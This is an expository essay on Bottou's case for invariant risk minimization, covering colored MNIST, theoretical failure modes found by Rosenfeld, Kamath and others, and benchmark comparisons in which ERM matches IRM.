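Colored MNIST fits Bottou's extrapolation argument unusually well. The test distribution is eight times the second training distribution minus seven times the first, so the swap probability is 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%. This distribution is far outside the mixtures covered by robust learning, but it lies on the line through the two training environments. The learner also knows which environment each example came from, the only misleading feature is simple, and its reliability differs between the training environments. If color had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both, comparing them would not have shown that color was misleading.

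Theorem 9 does not explain the success, because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, randomly flipping a label is not the same as adding independent noise to it. The flips are still essential to the experiment, because without them shape would determine the label perfectly and color would be the less accurate predictor, at 80% or 90%.

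## Where the argument weakens: noiseless labels, failed guarantees and real benchmarks

In the last part of his talk, Bottou concedes that the way ordinary image collections are labeled weakens the case for learning invariant representations. Nobody flips a quarter of the labels in such a collection. The people who run it usually want labels that depend only on the picture, and they may ask several annotators about each picture to get them.

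### One function for every environment

Bottou distinguishes a phenomenon from its later interpretation. In the phone example, the phenomenon is whether the person was making a call when the camera took the picture, and the interpretation is the label annotators give the picture afterwards. The two are "close but not the same" because annotators will probably choose the label "giving a phone call" even for someone who only pretends to make a call for the camera.

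Training labels are usually annotators' interpretations of a picture. If the annotators' answers depend only on the picture and follow the same rule everywhere, a single function f* gives the right label in every environment. If the learner's family of functions also contains f*, this is the realizable case. Because f* makes no errors in any environment, it has the lowest error on the pooled data. With enough data, ERM therefore learns to match f* on every kind of input that occurs in at least one training environment. The same reasoning covers noisy labels, as long as each input has the same average label in every environment.

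Bottou sees good news in this, because ordinary training provides invariance "for free", and bad news, because the idea of an invariant representation becomes vacuous if "they're all invariant". Taken literally, "all" is too strong. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of cows and camels. In one environment, 80% of the cows and 20% of the camels stand on grass, and in the other, 90% and 10% do. A representation that keeps only the background is not invariant, because a green picture shows a cow 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. But the complete picture is invariant, as is any representation that keeps enough of it to compute f*. The invariance condition therefore gives the learner no reason to discard anything.

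The percentages for cows come from Arjovsky and colleagues, who use them to introduce IRM. Bottou's later reasoning implies that ERM should solve their example with enough data, because the cows that are not on grass show that grass is not essential. But in his two main demonstrations, the three-variable system and colored MNIST, the misleading feature keeps its advantage no matter how much data there is. He adds in his slides that many real problems "are not like that".

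### Where pooled training can still fail

The IRM paper closes with an invented conversation between two students, who agree that ERM is strong in the realizable case and then look for its limits. One limit is the amount of data, because a network with more parameters than examples can reach zero training error in many ways, and training tends to favor the simpler ones. In the students' example, the label is a million times a combination of its causes, and its effects are roughly a million times the label. Predicting the label from its causes requires weights of about a million, but predicting it from its effects requires weights of only about a millionth, so a training procedure that prefers small weights will rely on the effects.

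*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021), which Bottou co-authored, includes a small test with the same difficulty. Five inputs describe an animal and five describe its background. The label depends only on the animal, so a perfect linear rule exists, but the animal inputs are a hundred times smaller than the background inputs. In the three training environments, the background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time. Aubin and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples from each environment, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ERM rule was wrong 42% of the time on average, and IRMv1 did no better, with an error of 45%. A rule trained with shuffled backgrounds made no errors. The perfect rule needs large weights, which gradient descent has difficulty reaching. Shortage of data is not the obvious explanation, since there were 30,000 examples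 and only ten inputs.

Another limit is the range of the inputs. If the test pictures look unlike anything in the training environments, the data do not determine f* for those pictures. The students suggest that invariance might still help if the true relationship is simple, for example linear, so that a rule learned in one region also holds in another. This is an extra assumption that may fail.

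Invariance has the clearest chance to help when people do not derive the label from the input, as when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result. The same shadow can then mean cancer more often in one hospital than in another, and pooling the hospitals' data hides that difference. The students expect similar trouble when a system predicts one part of its input from another. They also mention Bernhard Schölkopf's view that handwritten digits are another such case, because the writer's intention causes the pixels and not the reverse.

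### How many environments are enough?

Even where invariance could help, a learner has to detect it from a limited number of environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies this problem in a simple model. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two groups of hidden features. The invariant features follow a normal distribution centered on y times a fixed vector. The environmental features follow a normal distribution centered on y times a vector μₑ that changes with the environment. The learner receives a transformation of all the features that loses no information, and has unlimited data from each environment.

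If the transformation is linear, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features, barring exceptional coincidences. If there are no more environments than environmental features, and the vectors μₑ are linearly independent, IRM favors a predictor that uses environmental features.

For example, suppose there are two environmental features with noise of variance 1, and that μₑ is (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other. Each feature is more reliable in one environment than in the other, but their sum has a mean of 3y and a variance of 2 in both. The best weight on the sum is the same in both environments, so the sum passes the invariance test and improves the predictions. In a new environment with μₑ = (−1, −2), however, it points to the wrong label. A third training environment with μₑ = (1, 1) would have revealed the problem,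 because the sum's mean there is only 2y.

Colored MNIST has two training environments and only one misleading feature, so it is on the favorable side of this threshold. Photographs may contain thousands of misleading features. Aubin and colleagues found a similar threshold in one of their tests. With five misleading inputs and three environments, IRMv1 was wrong 49% of the time, which is about chance level. With about six environments, it came close to the best possible result. But on a regression problem that extends the three-variable example to ten inputs, three environments were nearly enough. IRMv1's average squared error was 11.2, compared with 13.4 for ERM and 10.4 for the rule trained with shuffled misleading inputs. The number of environments needed therefore depends on the type of problem as well as the number of misleading features.

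Rosenfeld and colleagues obtained a more damaging result for nonlinear predictors. They constructed a predictor that uses only the invariant features for inputs close to the training environments and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Nearly all training examples fall in the first region, so the invariance penalty is almost zero.

With 100 environmental features, noise of variance 1 and five training environments, such a predictor can match the ideal invariant one on all but about four in a million training examples. The noise alone typically puts an example about 10 units from its center. In a new environment whose center is at least 44 units from the training environments' centers and their mirror images, the predictor matches ERM on more than 99.9% of examples. If the environmental correlations also reverse strongly enough, it can be wrong on more than 97% of examples. Bottou's argument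 about negative weights does not cover this case, because a bell curve with a new center is not a weighted combination of the old ones.

The proof shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training a network will find it. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the proof relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorize them. Still, the proof explains why Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a nonlinear guarantee by assuming that each new environment removes some of the remaining false solutions.

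### What the dummy multiplier misses

Kamath and colleagues found a problem that more environments do not solve. They returned to their two-value version of colored MNIST and made shape the better clue: it disagrees with the label 10% of the time in both training environments, while color disagrees 20% of the time in one and 25% in the other. Let a be the predictor's output when shape and color both point to +1, and b its output when shape points to +1 and color to −1. For the opposite inputs, the signs are reversed. If color disagrees with the label at a rate β, the slope that IRMv1 penalizes is zero when

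0.9a² + 0.1b² − 0.9a + 0.1b = β(a − b)[0.8(a + b) − 1].

For this to hold at two different values of β, both sides must be zero. The right side is zero if a = b, meaning the predictor ignores color. This gives the intended solution, a = b = 0.8, and the useless one, a = b = 0. But the right side is also zero if a + b = 1.25, which gives two more solutions, with outputs of about 0.96 and 0.29 in either order. These depend on color but satisfy the condition for every β, so adding more environments of this kind can't rule them out. With a very large penalty weight, IRMv1 selects the one with a of about 0.96, because it has the lowest training error of the four.

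When Kamath and colleagues made color disagree with the label 90% of the time, this solution had an error of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the intended predictor. All three still choose labels by shape, so the difference in error comes from how confident they are. The full IRM condition would have rejected the bad solution, because it requires the average label at each output level to be the same in every environment. IRMv1 only checks whether rescaling all the outputs would reduce the error. Kamath and colleagues credit Bottou with part of the analysis. When they trained neural networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test error, so IRMv1 did less harm in practice than the theory predicted.

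IRM can also fail when data are limited. In another example, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates of shape and color by half a percentage point or less, roughly as random sampling might, and the strictest version of IRMv1 then found only the zero predictor. *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective* (Norman and Meir, 2025) describes a related result by Wald and colleagues, who showed that in the settings they studied, predictors that fit every training example perfectly, as large networks often do, cannot be invariant. Bottou's advice to aim for zero training error therefore suits the realizable case, but it can keep IRM from finding an invariant predictor when the labels are noisy.

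### Repairs and their assumptions

Several researchers have shown that invariance can work under more specific conditions. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compared how much data ERM and IRM need. When only the distribution of inputs changes, both converge to the same solution and neither has a clear advantage. When the environments differ through hidden common causes or through effects of the label, ERM remains biased however much data it receives, while IRM can come close to the desired predictor with a finite sample. This supports Bottou's distinction between annotated images and other problems.

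Ahuja and colleagues then addressed fully informative features, meaning invariant features that determine the label completely, in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). In this case, the invariance condition does not force a learner to discard misleading features. They added an information bottleneck, a constraint that favors representations containing less information. They proved that for linear classification, under restrictions on how the environments may differ, the combination works and invariance alone is not enough.

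Others have reduced the number of environments needed. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) uses the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues but replaces the penalty with a direct calculation from the data's averages and covariances. Using both allows one version to need only a fixed number of environments, however many misleading features there are. For the full IRM condition, Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors if there are finitely many possible inputs and the probabilities vary smoothly enough with some underlying parameter. They also show that continuity alone is not enough, because the relationship may change direction outside the training range.

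*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for nonlinear problems that first recovers the hidden variables behind the data, then identifies the direct causes of the label and trains a predictor on them. The guarantee requires the distribution of the hidden variables, given the label and the environment, to belong to a broad but specific mathematical family. It also assumes that no unobserved factor confounds the variables. These assumptions would be hard for an engineer to check from a set of photographs.

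### ERM on realistic benchmarks

The best-known practical comparison is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four authors. They tested nine training methods on seven image collections, each with several environments. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. They also compared three ways of choosing settings such as the penalty weight. The table shows accuracy in the hidden environments.

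| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven | ERM, colored MNIST | IRM, colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the hidden environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a clear advantage only on colored MNIST, and only when the researchers use data from the environment they are supposed to know nothing about. That result also accounts for IRM's small lead in the last row, since IRM is almost two points behind ERM on the other six collections. None of the eight alternatives beat ERM's average by more than a point under any of the three procedures. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four standard collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger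 network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images).

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a procedure for choosing its settings is incomplete. This is a serious objection to IRMv1, whose result depends heavily on the penalty weight. But the benchmark tests Bottou's argument less directly than it appears to. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label belongs to a given image. These datasets are therefore close to the realizable problems where Bottou had already predicted that invariance would add little. The comparison suggests that such problems are common in image recognition, but it provides much less evidence about biopsies.

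### From removing features to collecting them

Bottou later took a different approach with Jianyu Zhang and Lopez-Paz. Their paper *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) addresses a practical difficulty with methods like IRMv1: a penalty strong enough to achieve its aim is hard to optimize. They train a network in several rounds, arranging the data in each new round so that the features found earlier no longer help. They then train one network to represent all the features, and only afterwards apply a method such as IRMv1. Starting from this network improved six methods on colored MNIST. It also helped detect tumors in tissue images from different hospitals, where it made the results less dependent on chance.

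In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (2023), Zhang and Bottou trained the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and combined the resulting features. This made little difference on the original task, but when the task or the distribution changed, the combined features often did substantially better than a single network of the same total size. They explain that training does not encourage the network to learn features that don't reduce the current error, even if those features would be useful later. Unlike IRM, which discards features, this approach keeps more of them. This is especially useful when an engineer can train a new final layer on data from the new task.

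His interests have also broadened. In *More news*, a page of occasional notices on his website, he last wrote about causal invariance in June 2020 (Bottou, 2026). In a 2023 notice he described *Borges and AI*, an essay with Schölkopf that treats language models as machines for producing fiction. He was still interested in causal questions, and argued there that understanding a historical battle requires imagining how other decisions would have changed it.

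### Is causal knowledge necessary?

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt argue in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that a reliable system must learn about causes. They consider an agent that is told how its environment has changed and must then make a decision. They prove that if its decisions stay close to optimal under a large enough set of such changes, someone could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from those decisions. The model becomes more accurate as the decisions get closer to optimal.

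The theorem does not require the agent to have used IRM, or any other method designed to find causes. It also sets a much higher standard than most applications need. A medical predictor may need to work in the next hospital, but not after almost any conceivable intervention. Bottou's predictors, unlike this agent, also get no information about what has changed.

Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested the more modest kind of change in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). They took 16 prediction tasks from tabular data on subjects such as health, employment and education, and selected the variables that plausibly cause each outcome. They trained predictors in some environments and tested them in others. In every task, predictors that used all the variables were more accurate than those that used only the causal ones, in both the old and new environments. The causal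 predictors also lost at least as much accuracy when the environment changed.

The three-variable example usually behaves the same way until someone changes the link between the label and its effect. Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that such links were stable enough in their data to be worth using. These results do not contradict Richens and Everitt's theorem, which covers a far wider range of changes.
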